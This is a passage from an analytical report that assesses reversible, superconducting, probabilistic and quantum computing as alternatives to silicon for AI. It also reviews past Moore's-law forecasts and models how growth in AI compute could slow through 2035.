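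The baseline was a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. The comparison shows that the resonator recovers energy, but a well-optimised conventional adder would be harder to beat. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the team kept the logic simple and unoptimised because it put most of its effort into the resonator. Vaire's second chip is meant to compete on performance, power and area.

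*Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) mentions earlier circuits that saved more energy, by a factor of about 5 in a measurement and about 10 in simulations. But such figures mean little without the circuits' speed and the losses in the power supply, which can cancel the saving. Frank built the supply into the chip because, in his view, neither half of the system recovers a meaningful amount of energy alone.

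Much larger gains exist only in designs and theoretical estimates. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes a circuit that would recycle 29/30 of its energy on each clock cycle, and FirstPrinciples cites theoretical estimates of gains of up to 4,000-fold. According to *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021), the general obstacle is that the share of energy a device can recover depends on how slowly it switches compared with its natural settling time.

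Frank and Edwards (2025), in *Industry perspective*, argue that the industry will need reversible computing anyway, because its road maps project so little improvement in ordinary gates. The 2022 edition projected that gate efficiency would only double by 2037. That may be too pessimistic, since TSMC's targets for A14 imply a doubling in five or six years. Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. To reach the 90% recovery mentioned above, it would have to cut the adder's losses sevenfold while running it faster, so a competitive AI chip by then looks unlikely.

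### Switching with magnetic flux

Some metals lose all electrical resistance when they are cold enough. The basic switch in a superconducting circuit is the Josephson junction, two pieces of such metal with a very thin barrier between them. Current crosses the barrier without loss until it exceeds a critical value. The junction then lets through a single quantum of magnetic flux,

Φ₀ = h ÷ 2e ≈ 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers,

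where e is the charge of an electron. This produces a voltage pulse of about a millivolt that lasts two picoseconds. In single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic, a pulse during a clock tick stands for 1 and no pulse stands for 0.

The energy of a switch is roughly the critical current times Φ₀, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules for a current of 0.1 milliamperes. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026) gives a similar figure, 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and clock speeds of tens to hundreds of gigahertz. A slower type, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron (AQFP), changes its state gradually, as reversible silicon circuits do. Johnson (2026), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, puts its energy use at about 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a 2019 measurement of a similar loss in an 8-bit adder, 24kT per junction,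 or 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 4.2 kelvins.

Cooling takes back much of the gain. To remove one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvins and release it at 300, even a perfect refrigerator needs

(300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 70 joules.

Large helium plants need roughly 250 to 500 watts of power for each watt of heat they remove, and small coolers can need several thousand. The table uses 300. For present chips, it gives a range from about 10⁻¹⁶ joules to Thornton's estimate. The first figure follows from an H100's power if a twentieth of its 80 billion transistors switch on each clock cycle.

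| Type of switch | Energy at the device, joules | With cooling, joules |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon today | 10⁻¹⁶ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | the same |
| SFQ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| AQFP | 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Silicon at the estimated ceiling, with its wire | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | the same |

SFQ logic comes out 3 to 100 times better than present silicon, and AQFP about level with silicon's ceiling. Superconducting logic might therefore reach that ceiling decades before silicon does, but it wouldn't clearly pass it. The comparison is crude because a superconducting logic gate doesn't need the same number of junctions as a silicon gate needs transistors.

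It also leaves out the wires, where superconductors have a bigger advantage. Johnson estimates that sending a bit along a superconducting wire takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ with cooling. Fetching a bit from the main memory of a present AI chip takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules. But a superconducting chip can save that energy only if it has enough cold memory to fetch the data from.

### Too little memory

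A superconducting memory cell stores a bit as a current circulating in a loop. To hold one flux quantum (Φ₀), the current times the loop's inductance must be about Φ₀. A current of 0.1 milliamperes therefore needs an inductance of 20 picohenries, which takes tens of micrometres of ordinary wire, very large for a component on a modern chip. Very narrow wires of niobium-titanium nitride have much more inductance per micrometre, so they allow smaller loops.

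In September 2026 Imec showed superconducting wires 30 nanometres wide and Josephson junctions 150 nanometres across, at a density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimetre, Electronics For You reported. It has also proposed a process that would fit about 400 million junctions in the same area. If a memory cell needs at least two junctions, the demonstrated density allows fewer than 2 million bits per square centimetre, and the proposed one at most about 200 million. TSMC's densest SRAM holds nearly 5 billion. Even at the proposed density, a 120-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights would fill more than three wafers. Imec's design keeps the main memory in conventional DRAM, in a less cold part of the machine.

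### Superconducting projections and circuits

Imec has projected that a machine the size of a shoebox would do 20 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second on 500 kilowatts, including cooling. This speed isn't directly comparable with that of the Frontier supercomputer, which is measured with 64-bit numbers, although TechRadar called the machine 20 times as capable. The machine would do 4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, about 20 times as many as a Rubin chip, or 50 times as many if the comparison includes the rest of the data centre's power and GPUs use 40% of the total. That is still only a seventh of the estimated limit for silicon.

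Imec's other headline figure is a 100-fold gain in system power efficiency, according to EEJournal. That gain is relative to 7-nanometre chips, and AI companies have since moved to 3 nanometres. Cooling becomes more efficient as a system grows, and in imec's model the superconducting system overtakes a conventional one somewhere between ten and hundreds of petaFLOPS, according to All About Industries. Three Rubin chips already exceed ten petaFLOPS at 16 bits, so AI companies would have no trouble building systems large enough.

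Working circuits are far behind these plans. Researchers have run a 4-bit AQFP processor at 100 kilohertz and parts of it at 2.5 gigahertz. They have also run circuits of another type, with 40,000 junctions, at 3 gigahertz. Stray magnetic flux trapped as a chip cools can stop parts of it working, and this gets harder to prevent as circuits become denser. Neural networks on AQFP circuits have so far classified images. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) sets out a design for a generative model and reports finding no earlier work that had put one on superconducting circuits.

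*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips with an estimated five times the minimum energy physics allows, a claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. At 300 joules of cooling per joule dissipated, that advantage would shrink to about 3,000-fold. A single bit is also a poor guide to the energy that the wiring and control circuits of a full memory would use.

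Snowcap Compute, a company spun out of imec, expects its chips to do about 25 times as much computing per watt as today's best chips, even after counting the energy used for cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). This is more believable than imec's hundredfold figure, but it is also a projection. eeNews Europe reports that Snowcap planned its first test chips with customers for the end of 2026. Those chips will be more informative than any of the system studies, particularly if Snowcap publishes how much memory they hold.

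### Chips that use noise

Digital chips spend energy on making sure that the same input always gives the same output. Probabilistic chips do without that. Their basic element is often a p-bit, a circuit whose output jumps at random between 0 and 1. An input I changes the odds:

chance of a 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−I)).

A p-bit with an input of 0 has even odds of outputting a 1, and an input of 2 raises the chance to 88%. When engineers connect many p-bits, each one's output shifts the inputs of others, and the network moves randomly among its possible states. It visits each state with a frequency proportional to e^(−E), where E is an "energy" that depends on the connections. Developers can train the network by adjusting the connections until the states it visits most often resemble the training data. The trained network then generates new examples as it runs.

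Continuous noise can do mathematics too. Suppose that several electrical oscillators are coupled so that a set of voltages x has the energy ½xᵀAx, where A is a matrix that describes the couplings. Heat makes the voltages fluctuate, and physics fixes how they vary together:

covariance of x = kT × A⁻¹.

An engineer can invert a matrix by setting the couplings to match it, recording the voltages for a while and calculating their covariance. For a single oscillator, this means that a stiffer spring wobbles less.

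Normal Computing, an American start-up, has built a thermodynamic computer from eight coupled circuits on a board. *Thermodynamic computing system for AI applications* (Melanson et al., 2025) describes using it to draw random samples and invert 8 × 8 matrices. Any phone can do both almost instantly, and the researchers expected an advantage over GPUs only for far larger matrices. Precision also improves only with the square root of the measuring time, so halving the error takes four times as long.

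Aifer and colleagues, many of them at Normal Computing, argue that such chips might do well because the physics of a circuit is far more complex than the logic engineers get out of it. Simulating the voltages in a single NOT gate for one clock cycle can take millions of floating-point operations, yet the gate performs only one logical operation. They concede that this extra complexity is useful only if someone finds an algorithm that needs it. They also suggest that a chip should have to beat a GPU in both time and energy, since designers can usually improve one by sacrificing the other.

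Normal's later chip, CN101, is digital and made with an ordinary silicon process. It represents a number as the share of 1s in a random stream of bits, so a single AND gate can multiply two numbers. If one stream is 1 half the time and another is 1 four-tenths of the time, the gate outputs a 1 about two-tenths of the time. Accurate results require long streams. With N bits, the typical error in a share p is √(p(1 − p)/N), so getting 0.2 right to within 0.01 takes 1,600 bits, and a precision of 1 in 256 takes more than 10,000. Because the gate has to run for thousands of cycles, it may use no less energy than a larger circuit that does the multiplication in one cycle.

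One of Normal's CN101 chips has run a small image-generating model, and several together have run a more modern type of model, which turns noise into data step by step. This is progress for the field. But when Normal announced the chip in 2025, it was aiming for up to a thousandfold gain in energy efficiency, and running these models doesn't show such a gain.

Jelinčič and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, calculated that p-bit chips from Extropic, another American start-up, could generate images with about a ten-thousandth of the energy a GPU uses. The images were small black-and-white pictures of clothes. The company had measured only one component, a transistor circuit that uses about 350 attojoules (3.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) to produce a random bit. The estimate combines that measurement with simulations of the other components,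 so it is a forecast for a chip that had not yet run the test.

Related chips have done well in measurements, though on a narrower task. The University of Minnesota's *Coupled-oscillator-based Ising chip COBI proves significantly superior in key benchmarking tests* reports that COBI, a chip made of coupled oscillators, solved optimisation problems with up to 100 times less energy than a software solver.

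Language models are a bad fit for probabilistic chips. A model with 450 billion active parameters does about 900 billion operations to produce a token and then makes one random choice among the candidates, so eliminating the work of that choice would save nothing noticeable. Probabilistic chips could take over a large share of AI only if developers switched to models that consist mostly of random sampling and those models worked as well at full size as present ones.

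### What quantum computers are good for

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes. Each operation can change all the amplitudes at once. But measuring the qubits yields only n ordinary bits, so an algorithm has to make the amplitudes of the wrong answers cancel out before the measurement. For most problems, nobody knows how to do this and get the answer much faster than a conventional computer would.

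The clearest exception is the simulation of quantum physics. A conventional computer needs 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, amplitudes to store the exact state of 50 interacting two-level particles. At 16 bytes each, these amplitudes would fill the memory of about 225,000 H100s, and each extra particle doubles the memory needed. A quantum computer needs 50 reliable qubits, plus a few for bookkeeping, and can simulate how the particles change over time in a number of steps that grows only modestly as particles are added.

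Chemists and materials scientists would like to use quantum computers to study catalysts, batteries and superconductors. The standard test case is FeMoco, part of the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen into fertiliser. *Even More Efficient Quantum Computations of Chemistry Through Tensor Hypercontraction* (Lee et al., 2021) estimates that a machine with four million physical qubits could calculate FeMoco's energy in about four days.

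The exponential advantage is uncertain even in chemistry. Chemists usually want a molecule's lowest-energy state, and a quantum computer finds that quickly only if it starts from a good guess. Conventional programs don't need to store all the amplitudes, because good approximations use far fewer. In *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry*, Seunghoon Lee and colleagues (2023) looked for molecules where conventional methods need exponentially more computation as the system grows, and did not find convincing evidence of a general exponential advantage. A smaller speedup could still be valuable. The case for an exponential advantage is stronger for simulating how quantum systems change over time.

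Climate models and brain simulations don't have this structure. They track many ordinary quantities, and scientists want most of them as output.

### How a quadratic gain disappears

For many other problems, quantum computers offer a quadratic gain. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches N possibilities in about √N steps. That sounds like a lot when N is a trillion, but each step is very slow. Suppose that a conventional computer needs M² steps of length c and a quantum computer M steps of length q. The two finish together when M² × c = M × q, or M = q/c. By then the quantum computer has been running for

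M × q = q² ÷ c.

Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2021) applied this formula in *Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage*. They estimated that one error-corrected Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds. In the most favourable case they considered, a step uses 100 of these gates and takes 17 milliseconds, while a conventional processor core does 100 simple operations in 33 nanoseconds. The quantum computer catches up after (0.017)² ÷ (3.3 × 10⁻⁸) seconds, or 2.4 hours. For simulated annealing, a common optimisation method, they estimated 440 milliseconds per quantum step and 7 nanoseconds per conventional step, so the quantum computer catches up after 320 days.

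That comparison is with a single conventional core. If S cores share the conventional work, the break-even time is S times as long. The last row of the table is calculated the same way for a quartic gain, where M quantum steps replace M⁴ conventional ones.

| Problem | Against one core | Against 1,000 cores | Against a million cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest step, quadratic gain | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
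| Simulated annealing, quadratic gain | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Simplest step, quartic gain | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

Because q is squared, quantum gates ten times as fast would cut the break-even times for quadratic speedups a hundredfold. That would help with the first row, but simulated annealing would still take nearly nine years to break even against only a thousand cores.

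Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, reached the same conclusion with assumptions more favorable to quantum computers. They compared a single Nvidia A100 with a hypothetical future quantum computer that has 10,000 error-corrected qubits and takes 10 microseconds per operation. To overtake the GPU within two weeks, the quantum computer generally needed at least a cubic or quartic speedup. They also pointed out that such a machine takes in data slowly. If it reads all 10,000 qubits every 10 microseconds, it handles 10⁹ bits a second, thousands of times fewer than a GPU reads from its memory.

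This rules out training today's kind of AI model on a quantum computer. Loading 450 billion 8-bit parameters once at 10⁹ bits a second would take an hour. Training on 27 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million takes nearly 7 million steps, so if every step required reloading the parameters, the loading alone would take about 770 years. A new algorithm could change that only if it needed far less data as well as far less arithmetic. Quantum computers could more plausibly help AI by producing accurate chemical data for models to learn from.

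### Error correction and company plans

In October 2025 the American company IonQ reported that its two-qubit operations failed about once in 10,000 times, but a long chemistry calculation needs billions of operations. Error correction spreads one "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks them for signs of error without measuring the data. It helps only if the physical error rate is below a threshold, because otherwise the extra qubits add more errors than the correction removes.

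In December 2024 Google showed that its Willow chip operates below that threshold. Each time the researchers enlarged the grid of qubits, from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 to 7 × 7, the logical error rate fell by a factor of about 2.14. At the largest size it was 0.143% per round of checks. A d × d grid needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, including those that do the checking. At the same rate of improvement, reaching one error in 10¹² rounds would take a grid of about 63 × 63, or nearly 8,000 physical qubits for one logical qubit. If engineers raised the factor to 4, about 3,000 would be enough.

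Other designs need fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. IBM has published a code that stores 12 logical qubits in 288 physical ones, though it requires connections between distant qubits on the chip. Quantinuum, which uses trapped ions, reported 48 logical qubits from 98 physical ones in November 2025. Its qubits are much more accurate than superconducting ones, but each operation is far slower, which lengthens the break-even times above.

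IBM's 2025 road map targets 200 logical qubits and 100 million operations in 2029, and 2,000 logical qubits and a billion operations in 2033. Simulating FeMoco would take roughly the 2033 machine, or a slightly better one. IonQ's far more ambitious plan is to reach two million physical qubits by 2030, an increase of several orders of magnitude in five years. The demonstrations so far suggest that error correction is an engineering problem companies can solve, but they don't support growth that fast. It is reasonable to expect useful calculations in chemistry and materials by the early to mid-2030s.

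### Which could matter most

The table ranks the four technologies by how close each is to doing paid work better than conventional chips, and by how much of the demand from AI and large simulations it could meet if it succeeded.

| Technology | Maturity | Furthest test | Possible share of demand | Work it could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 1st | small generative models on silicon chips | 3rd | sampling and some optimisation |
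| Quantum | 2nd | tens of logical qubits | 4th | chemistry, materials and other quantum physics |
| Superconducting | 3rd | circuits with tens of thousands of junctions | 1st | most AI training and inference |
| Reversible | 4th | an adder that saves 29% | 2nd | the same, where power matters more than chips |

Quantum computing and superconducting logic could reasonably swap places in the second column, because superconducting circuits have existed for decades. But quantum companies have more money and a clearer series of steps from what they have shown to what they need. Existing factories can make probabilistic and reversible chips, while superconducting chips need new materials and production lines.

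Of the four technologies, superconducting and reversible chips are the two that could take on most AI work, but they are also the furthest from doing it. Superconducting chips need a hundredfold increase in density just to match imec's proposal, and new manufacturing technologies take about five years to reach high volume once they work. Neither type of chip is likely to supply a noticeable share of AI computing before the late 2030s. By then, silicon would be 20 to 40 times as efficient as it is now if it kept improving at its present rate.

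## Forecasts of when growth will slow, and how earlier ones fared

New kinds of chip probably won't supply much AI computing before the late 2030s, so growth over the next ten years depends on silicon and corporate spending. People have been forecasting the end of silicon's progress for about fifty years, and they have usually predicted it too early. The Intel engineer Mark Bohr joked that the end of Moore's law is "always 10 years away", according to The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*.

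### Predicted ends of Moore's law

One well-documented mistake concerns optical lithography, which prints chip patterns with visible or ultraviolet light. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that experts had been confidently predicting its end since 1977. They used the formula

smallest feature = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture,

where k depends on the lens and on the light-sensitive coating. They took k to be 1, the shortest practical wavelength to be 0.24 micrometres and the largest useful aperture to be about 0.167, which gave a limit of 1.44 micrometres.

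The formula was right, but its inputs changed. A wider lens has a shallower focus, and the experts had based their figure for the aperture on chipmakers wanting a focus three times as deep as the smallest feature. During the 1980s chipmakers learned to work with a shallower focus, lens makers built much wider lenses, and better coatings brought k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts had lowered the limit to about 0.2 micrometres and expected chipmakers to reach it within three or four years. They were wrong again, as China's factories still use optical machines to make 7-nanometre chips.

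The table lists four other forecasts. Moore described his doubts about wafers in *Gordon E. Moore*, a Scientific American interview from the late 1990s. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* recounts the forecast by Intel's Pat Gelsinger. Robert Colwell of DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave his forecast in Scientific American's *End of Moore's Law*.

| Forecast | Reasoning | Outcome |
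|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1975: components per chip will double every two years instead of every year | Designers were running out of ways to pack components more tightly | Very accurate |
| Moore, by the 1990s: wafers won't grow beyond 200 mm | A silicon crystal hangs from a thin seed that can bear only so much weight | Factories use 300 mm wafers |
| Gelsinger, 2002: processors will run at 30 gigahertz by 2010 | Clock speeds had been doubling nearly every 18 months | Heat kept them near 4 gigahertz |
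| Colwell, 2013: the last node will be 7 nm in 2020 or 5 nm in 2022 | New factories might not earn back their cost | TSMC reached 3 nm in 2022 and 2 nm in 2025, but transistors hardly got cheaper after 5 nm |

Forecasts that relied on one physical barrier mostly failed, because engineers changed something else. Colwell was wrong about the nodes but nearly right about the economics. The industry's last joint road map, from 2015, was also nearly right about the economics. Physics Today reported that the road map also expected manufacturers to keep raising density by stacking transistors, but no maker of logic chips yet stacks them in volume production.

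Moore's 1975 forecast did well because he looked at where the growth came from. According to Semiconductor Digest, he attributed it to finer lines, larger chips and cleverer design, and expected the gains from cleverer design to run out in four or five years. The same approach works for AI hardware, where spending is the source of growth that can't keep increasing at its present rate.

In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson claims a record of 38 to 0 on Moore's law. That record is a good reason to distrust the next announcement of a physical limit, but it doesn't reflect what the industry spent to get past the earlier ones.

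### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated part of that price. Doubling the density of chips on the usual schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists treat growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes one-eighteenth as much. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline at 6.8% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort about every ten years to keep growth constant.

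Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so research might stop growing if AI spending did. By the formula above, the rate of improvement would fall by 6.8% a year. If this applied to the price-performance of AI chips, which now grows 49% a year, growth would slow to about 22% a year after ten years. Total improvement over the decade would be 18-fold instead of 54-fold. This is only an illustration, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density, and AI chips also improve through better design.

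### How well trend lines predict costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well past trends predict the cost of a technology, using data on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted six proposed laws to the data available at earlier dates, then compared the resulting forecasts with actual costs.

Of the forecasting rules tested, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Under Wright's law, which an aircraft engineer proposed in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law used in the test, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two give almost the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did in nearly all the data. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017),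 again found Wright's law only slightly better.

If spending on AI chips levels off, their cumulative production will double less and less often. Wright's law then predicts much slower progress in price-performance, while Moore's law predicts no change. We can't tell from the historical data which law is right, because production of these technologies rarely fell.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend line is likely to be. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, using only the six most recent years of data each time. In their simplest model, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

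K × √(τ + τ²/m),

where K measures how much the yearly change varies, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term under the root comes from random shocks that add up over time. The second arises because the forecaster has to estimate the trend itself.

For transistors, K, which measures how much progress varies from year to year, is 0.24. If AI chips vary as much, a forecast nine years ahead from nine years of data has a typical error of 0.24 × √18, or about 1.0 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of 2.8. Good and bad years also tend to cluster, which raises the factor to about 3.9. Price-performance that grew 49% a year would improve 36-fold in nine years, so a reasonable range is 9-fold to 140-fold. The actual figure would fall outside that range about one time in three.

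Even this range may be too narrow, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen. Their test is therefore weak evidence of how often progress stops altogether. They also found that progress was slightly slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead, though they had much less data for those forecasts.

### Forecasts for AI computing

In the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when developers could afford to train AI that would transform the economy. Cotra assumed that hardware price-performance would double every two and a half years and level off after improving about a millionfold. So far it has doubled faster, every 1.7 years.

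The millionfold limit looks too high for silicon. Even if manufacturers gave chips away and the chips reached the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated, computing with 16-bit numbers would be about 2,300 times cheaper than on an H100 in 2023 (a factor of 11 from free chips and 207 from efficiency). Using numbers with fewer bits would help, but most of the remaining improvement would have to come from far cheaper electricity or a technology other than CMOS.

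In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined power, chips, data and communication delays, and concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, with power the tightest limit. Construction has roughly kept up with that forecast. Colossus 2 could do about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, and if the capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every eleven months, as Meta's plans for Hyperion imply, a three-month run there will reach about half of Epoch AI's figure by the end of 2030. But in 2026 memory has been scarcer than power, and most of Anthropic's models took less than a thousandth of the operations that Epoch AI thought possible.

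The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a panel's review of the evidence, found that power and chips were unlikely to stop growth before 2030 if investment held up. Nothing since has contradicted this. Memory chips are in short supply, but the supply is still growing. The assumption about investment is the weakest part of the forecast, because the largest buyers now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in.

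Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculated what would happen if investment stopped growing. The calculation follows the largest training systems:

1. GPT-4's system of 2022 did 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and a site planned for 2026 would do 1.1 × 10²¹. That is growth of about 3.55-fold a year.
2. The cost of such systems was rising 2.35-fold a year, so one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure barely plausible and the 2030 figure impossible without a huge commercial success.
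3. If spending stops growing after 2028, only price-performance remains, at about 1.4-fold a year.
4. Systems would have become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4-fold a year, the next 2,000-fold takes until about 2050.

Epoch AI's current figure of 49% a year moves the last date to about 2047. One reader replied that computing would become cheaper once demand stopped growing, because chip designers' profit margins would shrink. Nesov calculated that this would save less than three years.

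Companies have reached the computing speed that Vladimir Nesov forecast for 2026, since Colossus 2 does about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. He forecast 1.5 × 10²² for 2028, but Hyperion is due to have only a quarter of that in January 2028, so growth may slow a little earlier than he expected. In 2026 he guessed, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, that hardware would allow models with 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, with each tenfold step taking twice as long as the one before.

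Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 from a different argument. Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the industry's chips, quadrupling their computing power every year would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI made the economy grow far faster.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

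In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow even if investors stayed willing to pay, because larger projects take longer. It estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, at different levels of investment:

| Main task | Developer's investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
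| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to a project's length. Epoch AI also assumes that investors, unsure what a thousandfold expansion would earn, will fund a smaller step first and wait for its returns before deciding on the next. Longer projects lengthen these waits, which slows growth.

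Epoch AI's example was OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of computing and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with longer lead times it would take until about 2035. The following steps reproduce the result:

1. From $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase. At 2.2-fold a year it takes 5.3 yearly steps, which lead from mid-2025 to late 2030.
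2. A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases, so the last step takes 1.8 years longer than the first.
3. On average a step takes 0.9 years longer, so the 5.3 steps together take 4.8 years longer.
4. The trillion-dollar mark therefore moves to 2035.

This works only if each step must wait for the previous one to finish. If companies overlap the steps, the total delay is just the 1.8 years. The length of the delays is also uncertain. Epoch AI mentions 8 months per tenfold increase in one place and thinks 4 months is plausible.

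| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Each step waits for the last | Steps overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2035 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2034 | 2032 |
| 4 months | 2032 | 2031 |

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is faster growth than in the model above, where OpenAI's computing roughly doubles in the first year. If yearly spending is used as a proxy for the value of its computing, a calculation that starts from $50 billion and threefold growth reaches a trillion dollars earlier, in 2031.

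Large data centres haven't become slower to build either. The table gives two to three years for a very large site, and Epoch AI now finds that a site takes about 2.1 years to reach one gigawatt. Colossus 2 nearly reached that capacity in 18 months. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but its first phase is now due in early 2028. OpenAI also started on other sites before its Abilene site had been shown to work.

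Chip factories fit the model much better, since TSMC and the memory makers take two years or more to build new ones. Long lead times are therefore a good reason to expect slower growth, but mainly because they limit the supply of chips. There is little sign so far that long lead times make AI companies wait before investing.

### Whether AI could speed up its own hardware

AI might shorten these delays by designing better chips, planning factories and eventually controlling robots that build them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more generally that AI could bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total effort would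 grow much faster.

By Bloom and colleagues' figures, if AI raised the chip industry's effective research effort 18-fold, that would make up for another four decades of falling research productivity.

The usual reply is that much of the work is physical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* itself expects slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Engineers can test much of a chip's design in simulation, but to test a new manufacturing process they have to send real wafers through hundreds of steps. Epoch AI also estimates that a new advanced factory takes four to five years, including about three years of construction. Even if AI eliminated the time spent on planning and permits, the factory would be finished only about a third sooner.

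Robots could shorten construction, but companies would first have to build a great many of them. People can sometimes build quickly without AI. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus 1 data center in 122 days instead of the typical one to two years, although it used an existing building and bought chips that TSMC already knew how to make. A chip factory is harder to build quickly because it needs ASML's machines, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive.

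AI will probably speed up chip design well before it speeds up factory building. Better designs could raise price-performance within a few years, while a factory that AI helped to plan in 2028 would still open in the early 2030s. AI could change hardware progress a great deal in the 2030s, but it is unlikely to end this decade's shortages.

### Three scenarios for 2035

The scenarios below start from the new capacity that companies buy in 2026, which counts as 1. All three assume that it grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028 and that price-performance supplies 1.49-fold of that growth. They differ in what happens next:

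- **Steady growth:** new capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, so 2.5⁹ ≈ 3,800.
- **Flat spending:** spending stays at its 2028 level after inflation, and price-performance keeps improving, so 2.5² × 1.49⁷ ≈ 100.
- **Flat spending and prices:** price-performance also stops improving after 2030, so 2.5² × 1.49² ≈ 14.

| New capacity per year, 2026 = 1 | 2028 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 6 | 39 | 3,800 |
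| Flat spending | 6 | 14 | 100 |
| Flat spending and prices | 6 | 14 | 14 |

Steady growth until 2035 is very unlikely. Companies would have to spend about $35 trillion on AI chips in that year, close to a third of the world's current annual output. If energy efficiency improved 34% a year, the new chips would also need about 270 times as much power as those of 2026. Patel estimated 20 gigawatts for the United States in 2026, which would scale up to roughly 5,500 gigawatts. He puts the limit set by the world's EUV machines in 2030 at 200 gigawatts. Growth at this rate could last until about 2030, but another five years of it would require AI to have already transformed the economy.

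Flat spending is more plausible. New chips in 2035 would need about seven times as much power as those in 2026, or about 150 gigawatts, which is below the ceiling. But the hundredfold figure assumes that price-performance would keep improving just as fast after the market stopped growing. If research effort stopped growing in 2028 and its productivity fell at the rate Bloom and colleagues found, the increase by 2035 would be about 60-fold.

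Wright's law gives an even lower figure. Cost currently falls 26% with each doubling of the total capacity ever produced. If that relationship holds and spending stays flat, by 2035 price-performance would be only 3.3 times its 2028 level, instead of 16 times, and new capacity would be about 20 times its 2026 level. This may be too pessimistic, because AI chips also benefit from what manufacturers learn by making chips for phones and PCs. If spending levels off around 2028, a 20-fold to 100-fold increase in new capacity is a reasonable guide. Spending could also keep rising slowly, or fall sharply in a downturn.

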